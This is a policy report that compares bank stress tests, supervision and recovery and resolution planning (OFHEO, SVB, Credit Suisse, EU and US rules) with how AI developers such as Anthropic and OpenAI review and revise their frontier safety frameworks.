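The model's parameters for the size of a loan relative to the home's value went badly out of date. In data from before 2000, a loan for more than 90% of a home's value was about four times as likely to default as a loan for less than 60%. By the end of 2008 it was 16 times as likely. The published model predicted that about 0.5% of the mortgages would default within two years, but the actual rate was about 2.0% at the end of 2007 and 2.5% in 2008. Frame and colleagues ran the model with actual house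 prices and interest rates, so a mild scenario can't explain this error.

Re-estimating the same equations every quarter would have roughly halved the forecast error after 2006. Frame and colleagues then added credit scores, income documentation, local unemployment and county house prices. The local data improved the forecasts most, while credit scores and documentation made little difference.

The researchers also ran the full ten-year test with two different paths for house prices. On OFHEO's path, which was based on Texas and neighbouring states between 1984 and 1993, prices rose 2% over the first two and a half years and later fell 11% from their peak. In the actual bust after 2006, prices fell almost 18%, starting immediately. The earlier fall matters because mortgages are most likely to default in their first few years.

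The table shows the projected loss as a share of outstanding mortgages, and when it would have passed the legal minimum of 0.45%.

| Version of the model | Loss projected in September 2008, OFHEO's house prices | Passes 0.45% with OFHEO's house prices | Passes 0.45% with actual house prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 0.51% | Third quarter of 2008 | Fourth quarter of 2007 |
| Re-estimated every quarter | 1.70% | Fourth quarter of 2007 | Almost a year earlier |
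| Re-estimated, with extra variables | 3.70% | Near the end of 2007 | By the third quarter of 2006 |

If these mortgages were worth about $3.9 trillion, three-quarters of the companies' total, the three projected losses come to roughly $20 billion, $66 billion and $144 billion.

Either re-estimating the model or using the harsher prices would have brought the warning forward by three quarters. With both changes and the extra variables, it would have come two years before the collapse. OFHEO could have updated the model at the time, but it could not have known the path prices would take. A national fall that large had no precedent in the house-price indices, and the credit rating agencies did not expect it either. Frame and colleagues therefore don't treat the mild scenario as proof of a bad test, although they criticise the assumption that prices would rise at first.

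OFHEO left the model unchanged partly for legal reasons. The 1992 law required a test that anyone with the right data could apply, and OFHEO had to invite public comment before changing the rule. It published every equation and parameter in the government's official journal. In 1999 its acting director told Congress that the model "can't be a black box", because the companies needed to anticipate their capital requirements. Frame and colleagues argue that this turned the test into a compliance exercise. The companies had less reason to improve their own risk management, and could take risks that the published model missed.

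This history supports Barr's concern that public consultation slows changes to a model, but a regulator can still update a test after publishing it. The rule could have set the method and required OFHEO to re-estimate the parameters every year. OFHEO did issue technical amendments in 2006.

OFHEO was also politically weak. It depended on Congress for its yearly budget, while Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac spent $172.4 million on lobbying between 1998 and 2007. After OFHEO investigated Fannie Mae's accounts, its initial budget authorisation for 2005 made the money conditional on replacing its director. The Fed funds itself, so it is less exposed to this pressure.

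A better test would have given OFHEO an earlier warning, but probably wouldn't have saved the companies. The test counted only mortgages already on the companies' books. Congress's auditors had advised OFHEO not to include future loans because any assumptions about them would be "inherently speculative", but more than half of the companies' mortgages that defaulted in 2008 had been made in 2006 and 2007. Even the improved versions of the test implied that the companies could have survived the same crash two years earlier with no capital, which Frame and colleagues find implausible.

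By the time an improved test revealed the danger, OFHEO would have had to make the companies quickly raise a lot of capital or reduce their business. Either could have deepened the crisis by making mortgages harder to get just as the housing market began to decline.

### Silicon Valley Bank and the timetable

SVB took deposits mainly from technology and life science companies and put much of the money into long-term bonds. When interest rates rise, existing bonds lose value because new ones pay more. Most of SVB's deposits exceeded the limit for government insurance, so its customers had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble.

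On 8 March 2023 SVB announced that it had sold $21 billion of securities at a loss of $1.8 billion and was trying to raise new capital. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and managers expected them to withdraw over $100 billion more the day after. The two amounts together were about 85% of the bank's deposits. California's regulator closed SVB on 10 March.

SVB grew from $71 billion in assets to over $211 billion between 2019 and 2021, according to the Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* from its April 2023 review of the failure. Before 2018, banks with at least $50 billion in assets had to take the Fed's stress test every year. A law passed that year raised the general threshold to $250 billion, but let the Fed keep testing banks above $100 billion. The Fed's 2019 rules kept the test for these banks, but reduced it to once every two years for those in the lowest-risk category,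 which SVB later joined.

SVB's average assets passed $100 billion in June 2021. Under the new rules, a bank that crossed that threshold by the end of September became subject to the Federal Reserve's stress test on 1 January of the second year afterwards, which for SVB was January 2023. But the Fed tested banks in SVB's category only in even-numbered years, so SVB's first test was due in 2024. The Fed calculates that under the old rules SVB would have taken its first test in 2020 and another every year. The bank had run its own yearly stress test until 2018, when the new law removed that requirement.

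The timetable gave SVB more time to prepare just as its growth was making it riskier. The Federal Reserve later suggested an "entrance exam" for banks that are growing quickly towards a stricter set of rules, which would be an event trigger based on growth.

### A severe recession with low interest rates

Testing SVB earlier would not necessarily have revealed its main weakness. In the severe scenario of the Federal Reserve's *2022 Stress Test Scenarios* (2022), short-term interest rates stayed near zero, and the yield on ten-year government bonds fell to 0.75% and then rose gradually to 1.5%. Falling yields would have increased the value of SVB's bonds, but rates rose rapidly in 2022 and the bonds lost value.

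Before Silicon Valley Bank failed, the American Bankers Association (2022) pointed out that some financial conditions were already tighter than in the Fed's severe scenario, in which mortgage rates peaked at 3.8%. After the failure, the Congressional Research Service's *Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank, and P.L. 115-174* also pointed to the scenario's low rates and noted that the Fed had reduced the number of scenarios after the 2018 law.

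The Fed's assumption made sense for an ordinary recession, when weak demand usually brings rates down. The Fed had included rising government bond yields in its 2022 market shock, but it applied that shock only to banks with large trading businesses. Its baseline scenario, which resembled ordinary economic forecasts, also had rates rising, though far less than they actually did.

Baradaran (2014) argued in *Regulation by Hypothetical* that hypothetical scenarios cannot account for unprecedented events. This explains the failures of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac better than SVB's, because interest rates had risen many times before and OFHEO's test had included a sharp rise twenty years earlier. Baradaran also warned that investors can become complacent when a bank passes a test. If SVB had taken the 2022 test and done well, its depositors might have felt safer even though their risk was unchanged.

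Regulators' measure of capital also hid part of the problem. SVB could leave unrealised losses on bonds it was prepared to sell out of its regulatory capital. If it had counted them, as the old rules would have required, its CET1 ratio at the end of 2022 would have been 10.4% instead of 12.1%. Both were well above the 7.0% it needed, including its buffer. Even the 10.4% figure left out losses on bonds that SVB planned to hold to maturity.

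Liquidity rules would have been more revealing because SVB failed when it ran out of cash. The Fed estimates that in February 2023 the bank had only 83% of the liquid assets that the old rules would have required to cover 30 days of withdrawals in a crisis, a shortfall of about $14 billion. Under the lighter version that SVB was due to meet later that year, the same balance sheet would have passed with 102.5%. An extra $14 billion would not have covered the withdrawals of 9 March, but SVB would have fallen slightly short of the old standard as early as March 2022, and having to meet it might have made the bank change course sooner.

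### What supervisors found

Supervisors already knew about many of SVB's weaknesses. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as its peers, according to the *Executive Summary* of the Federal Reserve's review.

| Date | Finding | Response |
|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | Six findings on liquidity, including unrealistic assumptions about emergency funding | Liquidity rating remained satisfactory |
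| May 2022 | Inadequate board oversight, risk management and internal audit | First downgrade since at least 2017, in August |
| From July 2022 | SVB repeatedly failed its own liquidity stress test | Supervisors accepted the bank's description of the 30-day shortfall as "operational" |
| November 2022 | Unreliable models of interest-rate risk | Supervisors planned a downgrade but had not issued it when SVB failed |
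| By March 2023 | Weaknesses across most of the bank's risk management | Staff spent over seven months on an enforcement agreement and never delivered it |

The failed liquidity tests are especially important because they were relevant and their results were correct. At the end of August 2022, SVB's own estimate showed a shortfall of about $18 billion over 30 days. The bank planned to raise more funding but carried out its plans slowly. In October it changed its assumptions, which lowered the amount it needed by about $13 billion. Supervisors knew about the change and intended to assess it in 2023.

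SVB had done something similar with interest rates. It had breached its own limits on long-term interest-rate risk intermittently since 2017. In April 2022 it began assuming that customers would leave their deposits in the bank for longer, which made the risk look smaller without reducing it. From March to July it sold hedges against rising rates.

Supervisors considered a full examination of SVB's interest-rate risk in 2022, but postponed it until the third quarter of 2023 to examine governance and liquidity first. The Federal Reserve OIG (2023), the central bank's inspector general, concluded that examiners should have looked closely at the risks from rising rates. The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas* explains that supervisors concentrate on areas with poor ratings. SVB's rating for interest-rate risk had been satisfactory for years, so the area seemed less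 urgent, and without an examination there was little evidence to change the rating. A compulsory examination at fixed intervals would have provided that evidence regardless of the rating, provided that it came soon enough.

### Why nobody forced a change

A new and larger team took over SVB's supervision in 2021, a few months after the bank received satisfactory ratings. The new supervisors were reluctant to reverse those ratings so soon without more evidence. SVB was still reporting strong profits, and staff at the San Francisco Fed usually sought agreement from the Fed's board in Washington before changing a rating. Staff told the reviewers that they had also felt pressure since 2018 to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more proof before acting.

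The Fed attributes SVB's failure partly to the looser rules and the change in supervisory culture. Banks place more blame on weak enforcement. Jeremy Newell of the Bank Policy Institute told the House Oversight Committee (2023) that supervisors had failed to enforce liquidity and risk-management standards that already applied to SVB. The Fed's own review supports this argument on liquidity. SVB's liquidity shortfall broke a rule in force since July 2022, and the Fed concedes that supervisors should have demanded immediate action. But weak enforcement doesn't make the delayed stress test harmless, because the Fed would have published the result and used it to set a binding capital requirement.

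A better test would therefore have helped SVB only if it included rising rates and came early enough for the bank to raise capital or sell bonds gradually. A poor result published in late 2022 might have started the run sooner. Prompt action on the November 2021 findings seems more likely to have helped, because the bank then had more than a year to find stable funding and interest rates had barely begun to rise.

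Supervisors had failed to follow up on their findings in earlier cases too. In 2011 the Fed's inspector general reviewed 35 bank failures and found that many examiners had identified the main risks but had not acted in time. Two unfinished internal reviews after the 2008 crisis had reached similar conclusions.

In *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* (2026), Tarullo expects such failures to recur even under leaders who favour strong supervision. Senior officials find it hard to monitor individual supervisors' work, so they standardise it, which can discourage the independent judgement that supervision needs. Tarullo also notes that critics can blame supervisors for almost any bank failure, because Congress has never specified how safe supervision should make banks.

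## Bank recovery plans and resolution plans

A recovery plan sets out how a large bank would restore its finances in a crisis while it is still in business. A resolution plan, or living will, sets out how to wind up or restructure a failed bank without a public rescue.

A bank writes its own recovery plan, much as an AI developer writes its own safety framework, but the bank doesn't make the final decision on whether the plan is good enough. American banks also write their own resolution plans, while in the EU and Switzerland the authorities write them.

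### The European rule on recovery plans

The European Union's *Directive 2014/59/EU* (2014) requires banks to update their recovery plans at least once a year. Banks must also update them after any change to their structure, business or finances that could materially affect the plan, much as the EU now expects of AI developers. For example, a bank that buys a large competitor in February can't wait until December to update its plan.

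The recovery plan must include a wide range of options, such as selling a subsidiary or raising new capital, and explain how the bank would carry them out in time. It has to cover several severe scenarios, including trouble at the bank alone and a crisis across the financial system. The bank may plan to borrow from the central bank if it identifies the assets it would pledge, but it can't assume that the government will rescue it. The bank's board has to approve the plan before the bank submits it.

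The supervisor then has six months to assess whether the plan is reasonably likely to restore the bank's finances. It must also consider whether the bank could act quickly without harming the financial system, even if other banks were using their own plans at the same time. If ten banks intend to sell the same kind of bond, none is likely to get the price it expects. Under the EU's more detailed rules, reproduced in Better Regulation's *Article 18 Implementation of the arrangements proposed in the recovery plans*, the supervisor checks that the plan has enough "plausible and viable" options.

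For a banking group that operates in several countries, the national supervisors try to reach a joint decision within four months. If they can't agree, the group's lead supervisor normally decides.

A supervisor that finds material deficiencies can respond in stages:

1. It hears the bank's view, then gives the bank two months to submit a revised plan. It can extend this by one month.
2. If the revised plan is still inadequate, it can order specific changes to the text.
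3. If changing the text can't solve the problem, it must ask the bank to propose changes to its business.
4. If those proposals are inadequate too, it can order the bank to reduce its risks, prepare to raise capital, or change its funding or governance.

The last two stages matter because better drafting can't fix every flaw in a plan. If a bank's only saleable subsidiary depends on the parent company's computer systems, for example, the bank has to separate the systems before it can realistically promise a quick sale. After reviewing the plan, the supervisor can therefore require changes to the bank itself, though the bank can appeal.

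### From an indicator to a decision

A recovery plan also needs indicators that the bank uses to decide when to consider using the plan. The bank chooses the indicators, and the supervisor has to agree to them. Typical indicators are the bank's capital ratio and its available cash.

Suppose a bank has €100 billion of risk-weighted assets and a CET1 ratio of 14%. Its recovery plan sets an indicator at 12%. Loan losses then reduce the ratio to 11.8%, leaving the bank with €11.8 billion of CET1, its highest-quality capital.

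The staff who monitor the indicator report the breach to senior managers, who look at the options in the plan. Cancelling a dividend would preserve €0.4 billion of capital. Selling the leasing business at the value recorded in the accounts would remove €5 billion of risk-weighted assets. If the bank did both, it would have €12.2 billion of capital against €95 billion of risk-weighted assets, a ratio of 12.8%.

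The board then decides whether to use either option. It may do nothing, perhaps because it thinks the losses are temporary and a hurried sale would frighten depositors. It may also act before the bank breaches an indicator. But it must tell the supervisor without delay whether it has decided to act.

The board must therefore make a decision after the breach, but it can choose what to do. This commitment is weaker than the halt in OpenAI's framework for a model that reaches the Critical level. However, the bank's supervisor learns of the decision immediately and can challenge it.

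The bank's calculation also depends heavily on the sale price. If the best offer for the leasing business were €1 billion below its value in the accounts, the bank's ratio would be only 11.8% even after it cancelled the dividend and completed the sale.

### American resolution plans

The Dodd-Frank Act also requires large banks operating in the United States to submit plans explaining how they could go through bankruptcy without seriously damaging the financial system. The investment bank Lehman Brothers had made no such preparations before it collapsed in 2008, which made the disruption worse. The Federal Reserve reviews the plans together with the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits.

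The Federal Reserve and FDIC can jointly find that a bank's resolution plan is "not credible" or would not allow an orderly bankruptcy. According to their *Resolution Plan Assessment Framework and Firm Determinations (2016)*, the agencies then tell the bank what the plan's deficiencies are and set a deadline for correcting them. If the bank misses the deadline or its corrections are inadequate, the agencies can require more capital or liquid assets, or restrict the bank's growth and activities. After two more years they can order it to sell parts of its business.

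Less serious weaknesses count as "shortcomings", which the bank must correct in its next full plan. A weakness that only one agency considers a deficiency also counts as a shortcoming.

The original rule called for yearly plans, but neither the banks nor the agencies could keep to that schedule. The largest banks filed in July 2012, October 2013 and July 2015. The agencies took ten months to comment on the second round and nine months to comment on the third. According to FindKnowDo's *Federal Reserve and FDIC Explain Recent Resolution Planning Determinations*, the Government Accountability Office recommended a longer interval in April 2016, to give regulators time to review each plan and banks time to respond.

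In 2019 the agencies lengthened the intervals between plans. The largest and most complex American banks now file every two years and other large banks every three, alternating between a full plan and a shorter "targeted" one. A targeted plan covers capital, liquidity, important changes since the last plan and any other subjects the agencies select. Foreign banks with small American operations file only a reduced plan every three years.

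This gives the banks and the agencies more time, but the agencies now see a full plan from the largest banks only every four years, and from the others only every six. In between, the agencies depend more on choosing the right subjects for the targeted plans.

### The decisions of April 2016

The FDIC found the 2013 resolution plans of the eleven largest filers not credible. The Fed did not join that finding, so the banks faced no legal deadline or threat of sanctions. In April 2016 the two agencies agreed for the first time, rejecting the 2015 plans of five of the eight largest American banks.

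| Bank | Main deficiencies in its 2015 plan |
|---|---|
| Bank of America | Estimates of the cash its subsidiaries would need; triggers for sending them money and filing for bankruptcy |
| Bank of New York Mellon | Continuity of shared services; assumptions about a temporary "bridge bank"; slow progress in simplifying its legal structure |
| JPMorgan Chase | Estimates of cash needs; legal structure and options for selling businesses; winding down its derivatives; bankruptcy triggers |
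| State Street | Continuity of shared services; legal structure; assumptions about capital; estimates of cash needs |
| Wells Fargo | Material errors in the plan; continuity of shared services and preparations for selling regional units; legal structure |

Shared services include computer systems that one subsidiary runs for several others. If that subsidiary stopped working during a bankruptcy, healthy parts of the bank could fail with it. The agencies told the banks concerned to list every critical service and show which businesses relied on it.

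The Federal Reserve and FDIC's *Agencies announce determinations and provide feedback on resolution plans* (2016) reports that only the FDIC found Goldman Sachs's plan not credible, and only the Fed found Morgan Stanley's not credible. Because the agencies disagreed about these two plans, the banks had until July 2017 to correct them, while the five banks whose plans the agencies had jointly rejected had until October 2016. Neither agency found Citigroup's plan not credible.

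Four of the five banks corrected their deficiencies in time. Wells Fargo fixed the errors in its plan, but not the problems with its legal structure and shared services. In December 2016 the Federal Reserve and FDIC barred it from setting up international banking entities or buying non-bank companies (*Agencies announce determinations on October resolution plan submissions*, 2016). They would also limit the size of its non-bank business if its next submission failed. CNN (2016) reported that officials said the sanction was unrelated to the bank's ongoing scandal over its sales practices.

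Wells Fargo submitted another revision in March 2017, and the agencies accepted it and lifted the restrictions on 24 April (Federal Reserve and FDIC, *Agencies announce Wells Fargo has remediated resolution plan deficiencies*, 2017). The restrictions had lasted a little over four months. In November 2014, the agencies had told the bank about weaknesses in its planning without imposing penalties, and it had not adequately addressed them by July 2015. This contrast suggests that the restrictions helped, although the agencies' instructions had also become more specific.

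Planning also led to practical improvements in the banks themselves. By April 2016 all eight had adopted standard contract terms that temporarily stop trading partners from cancelling certain derivatives when a bank fails. Many had rewritten contracts with important suppliers so that services would continue, or had taken steps to simplify their legal structures. But none of the eight has failed since, so nobody knows whether their resolution plans would work.

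### What the Swiss regulator had approved at Credit Suisse

Credit Suisse was one of Switzerland's two large international banks. Its customers withdrew huge sums in October 2022, after years of losses and scandals, and again in March 2023, when several American banks failed. On 19 March the Swiss authorities announced that UBS, the larger of the two banks, would take over Credit Suisse with state support.

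The bank had three plans for such a crisis. The regulator, the Swiss Financial Market Supervisory Authority (FINMA), described their status at the end of 2022 in its *Resolution report 2023* (2023).

| Plan | Author | Purpose | FINMA's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery plan | Credit Suisse | Stabilise the bank without government help | Approved, but with room for improvement |
| Swiss emergency plan | Credit Suisse | Keep deposits and payments in Switzerland working if the group failed | Ready to implement |
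| Resolution plan | FINMA | Restructure or wind up the whole group | Bank's preparations largely complete in some areas, still progressing in others |

FINMA published these findings after Credit Suisse's rescue. Al Arabiya's *Credit Suisse crisis shows lessons to learn Swiss watchdog says* (2023) reported that the bank still scored green in every category.

When FINMA approved Credit Suisse's recovery plan, it checked whether the plan met the legal requirements as a whole, but did not confirm that the bank was ready to carry it out. It also sent the bank several written reminders to review its crisis preparations. An investor who saw only the green rating could easily have missed both the limits of the approval and the reminders.

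Favourable reviews had also reduced the bank's protection against losses. To reward progress on resolution, FINMA had given Credit Suisse and UBS the largest rebates the law allowed. The rebates cut the extra loss-absorbing capital the two banks had to hold by up to about 3.6% of their risk-weighted assets.

#### The recovery plan in the crisis

At the end of 2021, FINMA told Credit Suisse to give more attention in its plan to how long each measure would take. It also criticised the bank for describing the measures' effects on the group as a whole but not on its main companies. In April 2022 FINMA asked for specific emergency measures, but the bank began preparing some of them only after several more requests.

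The measures were much harder to use than the plan had assumed. According to FINMA's *Lessons Learned from the CS Crisis* (2023), the expected sale prices were "far from achievable", and the bank couldn't find buyers quickly for some businesses. Managers also refused to sell part of the wealth management division or list shares in the Swiss bank, because doing so would have damaged their core strategy. In October 2022 they decided against emergency loans from the central bank because they feared the stigma.

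These are different failures. A more rigorous review could have tested the sale prices and timetables, but reviewers would have found it harder to establish in advance whether managers would sell their best businesses. A recovery plan can list an option the board has formally approved but will never want to use.

FINMA also pressed Credit Suisse to prepare for a sale of the whole group, which its recovery plan had not included. The bank had to list possible buyers and set up an online data room where a buyer could examine its finances. It was reluctant, and FINMA had to intervene several times. These preparations were in place by March 2023, and FINMA believes UBS could hardly have examined the bank in time without them.

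### Why the authorities chose a merger

FINMA had four options on 19 March: the merger, a restructuring under the bank's resolution plan, nationalisation, or bankruptcy with the Swiss emergency plan. It had been preparing the restructuring since October. In November, 70 people from the bank's main foreign regulators took part in an exercise to calculate how much capital the bank would need.

FINMA had orders ready to sign for the restructuring, which would have wiped out the shareholders and the holders of one class of risky bonds. FINMA would also have converted other bonds into shares, increasing the bank's capital by about CHF 73 billion in total, and replaced the chair of the board.

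FINMA gives several reasons for preferring the merger. The authorities thought a takeover by UBS would restore confidence immediately, while a restructuring might not. Nobody had ever restructured a bank of this size and international importance in this way, and financial markets were already nervous. If the merger failed, the bonds that could absorb losses would still be there to protect other creditors, whereas a failed restructuring would leave only bankruptcy.

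The restructuring also could not supply the cash that Credit Suisse was running out of, because converting bonds into shares increases only a bank's capital. FINMA had designed its resolution planning mainly for banks that suffered large losses. It had also assumed two to four weeks for the final preparations, but in March it had only a few days.

The state would have had to provide or guarantee cash under either option. Switzerland had no permanent law allowing the government to guarantee central bank loans to a bank in resolution, so the authorities used emergency legislation. FINMA and the central bank had wanted such a law by 2018 at the latest.

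The Swiss emergency plan was no more attractive, even though FINMA had judged it ready to implement. It would have protected deposits, payments and other vital services in Switzerland, but the rest of the group would have gone bankrupt. FINMA expected considerable damage to the economy and the country's reputation even if the plan worked. Its rating was accurate for what the plan covered, but the plan was not designed to save the international bank.

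### What the inquiries concluded

FINMA never carried out its resolution plan for Credit Suisse but argues that the plan was still useful. The plan gave the authorities a valid alternative if the merger talks failed, and FINMA thinks the prospect of a restructuring gave Credit Suisse a strong incentive to agree to the merger.

The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial rules internationally, also thought that resolution would have been possible, according to finews.asia's *FSB*. But the Swiss parliament's inquiry found it unclear what the authorities would have done if the takeover had failed (Parliamentary Investigation Committee, 2024).

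FINMA has strong reasons to defend its own preparations, but foreign regulators had reviewed the documents and told it that they saw no obstacles in their countries, apart from an issue over American securities law. This is good evidence that FINMA could have begun the restructuring, but it doesn't show that customers would have stopped withdrawing their money.

In *Conduct of federal authorities in the context of the Credit Suisse crisis* (2024), the Parliamentary Investigation Committee blamed the crisis on years of mismanagement at Credit Suisse and found that no misconduct by the authorities had caused it. The committee reported that from 2012 to 2022 the bank lost a total of CHF 32.3 billion and paid CHF 31.7 billion in bonuses and other variable pay.

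The committee criticised FINMA's supervision as intensive but ineffective. Between 2018 and 2022, FINMA carried out 108 on-site reviews at the bank and recorded 382 points that needed action. It repeated some demands for years but rarely issued formal rulings, which would have been easier to enforce. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had also found many of its faults but did not make it correct them in time.

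Another criticism concerned a concession on capital rules that FINMA granted in 2017. Without it, the group's main operating company would have reported a capital ratio of 10% in late 2019 but only 5% by the third quarter of 2022, far less than the rules required. The concession was lawful, but it shows a general weakness of indicators. An indicator based on the reported ratio would have given a much later warning than one based on the ratio without the concession.

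The committee also concluded that Switzerland's rules for large banks focused too much on the domestic economy and were not designed for a crisis of confidence. Its recommendations included formal rulings and tighter limits on concessions. FINMA (2024) welcomed the committee's call for more supervisory powers and said it understood the criticism of the concession.

When assessing future recovery plans, FINMA intends to give more weight to timing and to whether banks can carry out their measures. It will also consider stricter conditions for approval, and wants regular crisis exercises that include very fast withdrawals. These changes address the clearest fault in the old reviews, since FINMA already had discretion over how to assess a recovery plan.

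### The American guidelines withdrawn in 2026

The United States has moved in the opposite direction. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises nationally chartered banks, has rescinded its enforceable guidelines on recovery planning, according to ABA Banking Journal's *OCC rescinds recovery standards for larger banks* (2026). The OCC had expanded the guidelines in late 2024, and the new version covered banks with at least $100 billion in assets and required them to test their plans.

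In October 2025 the OCC proposed rescinding the guidelines, and on 31 March 2026 it adopted the proposal without changes. It considered the planning documents speculative and of little use to a bank under stress, as Orrick's *OCC finalizes rule rescinding recovery planning guidelines* (2026) reports, and estimated that the change would save about $20 million. Jonathan Gould, the agency's head, argued in the announcement (OCC, 2026) that the guidelines distracted banks from "the real work of running a safe and sound institution".

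Credit Suisse's experience partly supports the OCC. Its recovery plan used unrealistic prices and included measures that managers wouldn't take, and it didn't save the bank. But the practical preparations for a sale were valuable, and Credit Suisse made them only because its regulator insisted. This supports testing plans more than abolishing them. The estimated savings are also tiny compared with the cost of a large bank's failure, so the guidelines would have been worthwhile even if they prevented very few failures.

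The OCC still expects banks to be well managed and to have appropriate processes for dealing with risk, according to PYMNTS's *OCC Rescinds Recovery Planning Guidelines for Large Banks, Citing Regulatory Burden* (2026). Its decision to rescind the guidelines leaves in place the Dodd-Frank Act's separate requirement for resolution plans.

The EU's directive reduces paperwork more selectively. Authorities can let a bank write a simpler recovery plan and update it less often than once a year if the bank's failure would be unlikely to do much harm to the financial system or the economy. They can restore the full requirements at any time.

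## How AI developers review and revise their own frameworks

A European bank must update its recovery plan at least once a year, and its supervisor can order changes. An AI developer's own executives and directors decide what to change in its main safety framework, and they usually decide when to change it. All the frameworks METR surveyed cover updates, but some of their promises are much firmer than others.

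### Promises to review the framework

Anthropic and OpenAI each have two frameworks. One is the company's own policy on catastrophic risk (Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework). The other explains how the company complies with the new laws in California and the European Union (Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework and OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework). When OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework in May, it described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach.

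The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) with OpenAI's policy and its *Frontier Governance Framework*. On 2 December 2026, Anthropic still listed version 3.4, from July, as current.

| | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular review | No fixed interval; the safety officer proposes updates "as needed" | "Periodic" review of the dangers it covers | At least every 12 months |
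| Reasons for an earlier review | No defined event | Significant new information | Legal staff consider new laws, capabilities, incidents and industry practice |
| Who decides on changes | Chief executive and safety officer propose; board approves after consulting the company's trust | Safety Advisory Group can recommend updates | Legal staff decide which updates are necessary; two board-level bodies oversee material ones |
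| Outside review | Roughly yearly check that Anthropic followed its main procedures | Optional tests of models and safeguards | Optional expert advice on risks and safeguards |
| Publication | New version by the day it takes effect, with a list of changes | List of changes in the document | List of material changes, with reasons, within 30 days |

None of the three documents requires an outsider to judge whether the framework is adequate. OpenAI's own staff assess this every year, but only for the legal document. Lawyers are well placed to check a document against the law, but whether a capability threshold is too high is mostly a technical question. OpenAI's safety staff can also propose changes.

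In version 2.1 of its framework, from March 2025, Anthropic promised to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it moved to a stricter set of safeguards. Version 3.4 no longer includes this promise.

The companies revise their policies at different rates. By Zhu's count, Anthropic has published nine versions, xAI five, Google DeepMind four, and OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft two each. OpenAI's current version dates from April 2025. The company was rewriting it by August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). A yearly review would have been due in April 2026, four months before the alarm over Astra.

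### Regular reports on the models

Both companies have made firmer promises about reviewing their models than about reviewing their main policies. Anthropic's Risk Reports are due every three to six months. Each report covers all the models available to the public on a chosen date no more than 30 days before publication, and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds. Anthropic must estimate the risk that remains after its safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it.

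In these reports, Anthropic must also describe any important cases in which its safeguards differed from those described in the previous report. If it began using a risky model internally between reports, it must consider whether that decision still looks reasonable in light of new information.

A Risk Report assesses models against the policy's thresholds, but the policy doesn't require it to assess whether those thresholds are right. A report can still help readers follow changes to the rules. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, for example, has a section on amendments since the previous report, including new definitions of two thresholds.

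The chief executive and the safety officer approve each Risk Report. If their case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models already pose similar risks, the board and the trust must approve it too.

Outside review is required only if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and its public version omits information needed to judge the overall risk. The trust can also request a review at other times. It must approve the reviewers, who can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. They see a nearly complete report and publish their comments, but Anthropic doesn't have to change its plans if they disagree.

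METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. Unlike Anthropic, however, METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the review, and METR had the right to say whether Anthropic had done so.

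Five days after METR's review, Anthropic told potential investors that it had met the threshold at which AI doubles the pace of AI progress. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), it based this claim on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models. The day before it made the claim, Anthropic had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible, but they leave it unclear whether outside review is now compulsory, because the requirement depends on a particular model crossing the threshold.

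Anthropic had also changed the definition of this threshold twice in 2026. In July it specified that the threshold would not be met if AI tools greatly sped up research while overall progress stayed constant or slowed, explaining that the threshold was meant to catch the start of dramatic self-improvement by AI. That aim is reasonable, and Anthropic later declared the threshold met anyway. But the episode shows how an ad hoc revision can change the standard for a scheduled report shortly before it is due.

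Under its governance framework, OpenAI decides every six months whether to update the safety reports on its most capable models. It must update a report sooner if something undermines its reasons for considering a model's risks acceptable, such as a serious incident or a material gain in capability from further training.

OpenAI can skip the six-monthly update if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the EU's code of practice, or if a more capable model is due within a month. The last exception avoids duplicate work because the new model will have its own assessment. However, customers may keep using the old model after the new one appears, and the old model's report could remain out of date.

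### Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026

Anthropic's largest recent revision replaced version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* with version 3.0 on 24 February 2026. The original policy defined capability levels and the safeguards each required. As GovAI explains, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Version 2.2 still allowed Anthropic to release a model only if the model was far enough below the next threshold or had the required safeguards.

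#### What changed

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework removed the general promise to pause. It now separates the measures Anthropic plans to take on its own from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone.

For the most capable models, the policy recommends that developers do much more than Anthropic itself plans to do. It recommends that, once AI can automate AI research, a developer make a strong argument that even malicious employees with full access could not use its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic plans to complete ambitious security research projects, keep and analyse records of all critical development work, and test its models and safeguards more thoroughly. These steps may help it make that argument, but it can continue development even if they don't.

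Anthropic still promises to delay development or deployment in two situations:

1. It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a model as capable as its own. It must then make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained.
2. It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument. It must then at least match their precautions.

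Neither promise applies if one close competitor has weak safeguards. Anthropic says it would still strongly consider pausing in other situations, and in April it added a sentence to clarify that it remained free to do so.

Anthropic also stopped specifying lists of safeguards for future capability levels. Under the new approach, a developer chooses the safeguards and evidence it thinks appropriate and argues that the risk is low enough. This makes the policy more adaptable, but outsiders will find it harder to tell whether the company has met its standard.

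Anthropic's rewrite of its framework introduced Risk Reports, outside review in some circumstances, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap of public goals. Anthropic says these goals are "not hard commitments", but it promises to report whether it meets them and not to weaken a goal just because it can't reach it.

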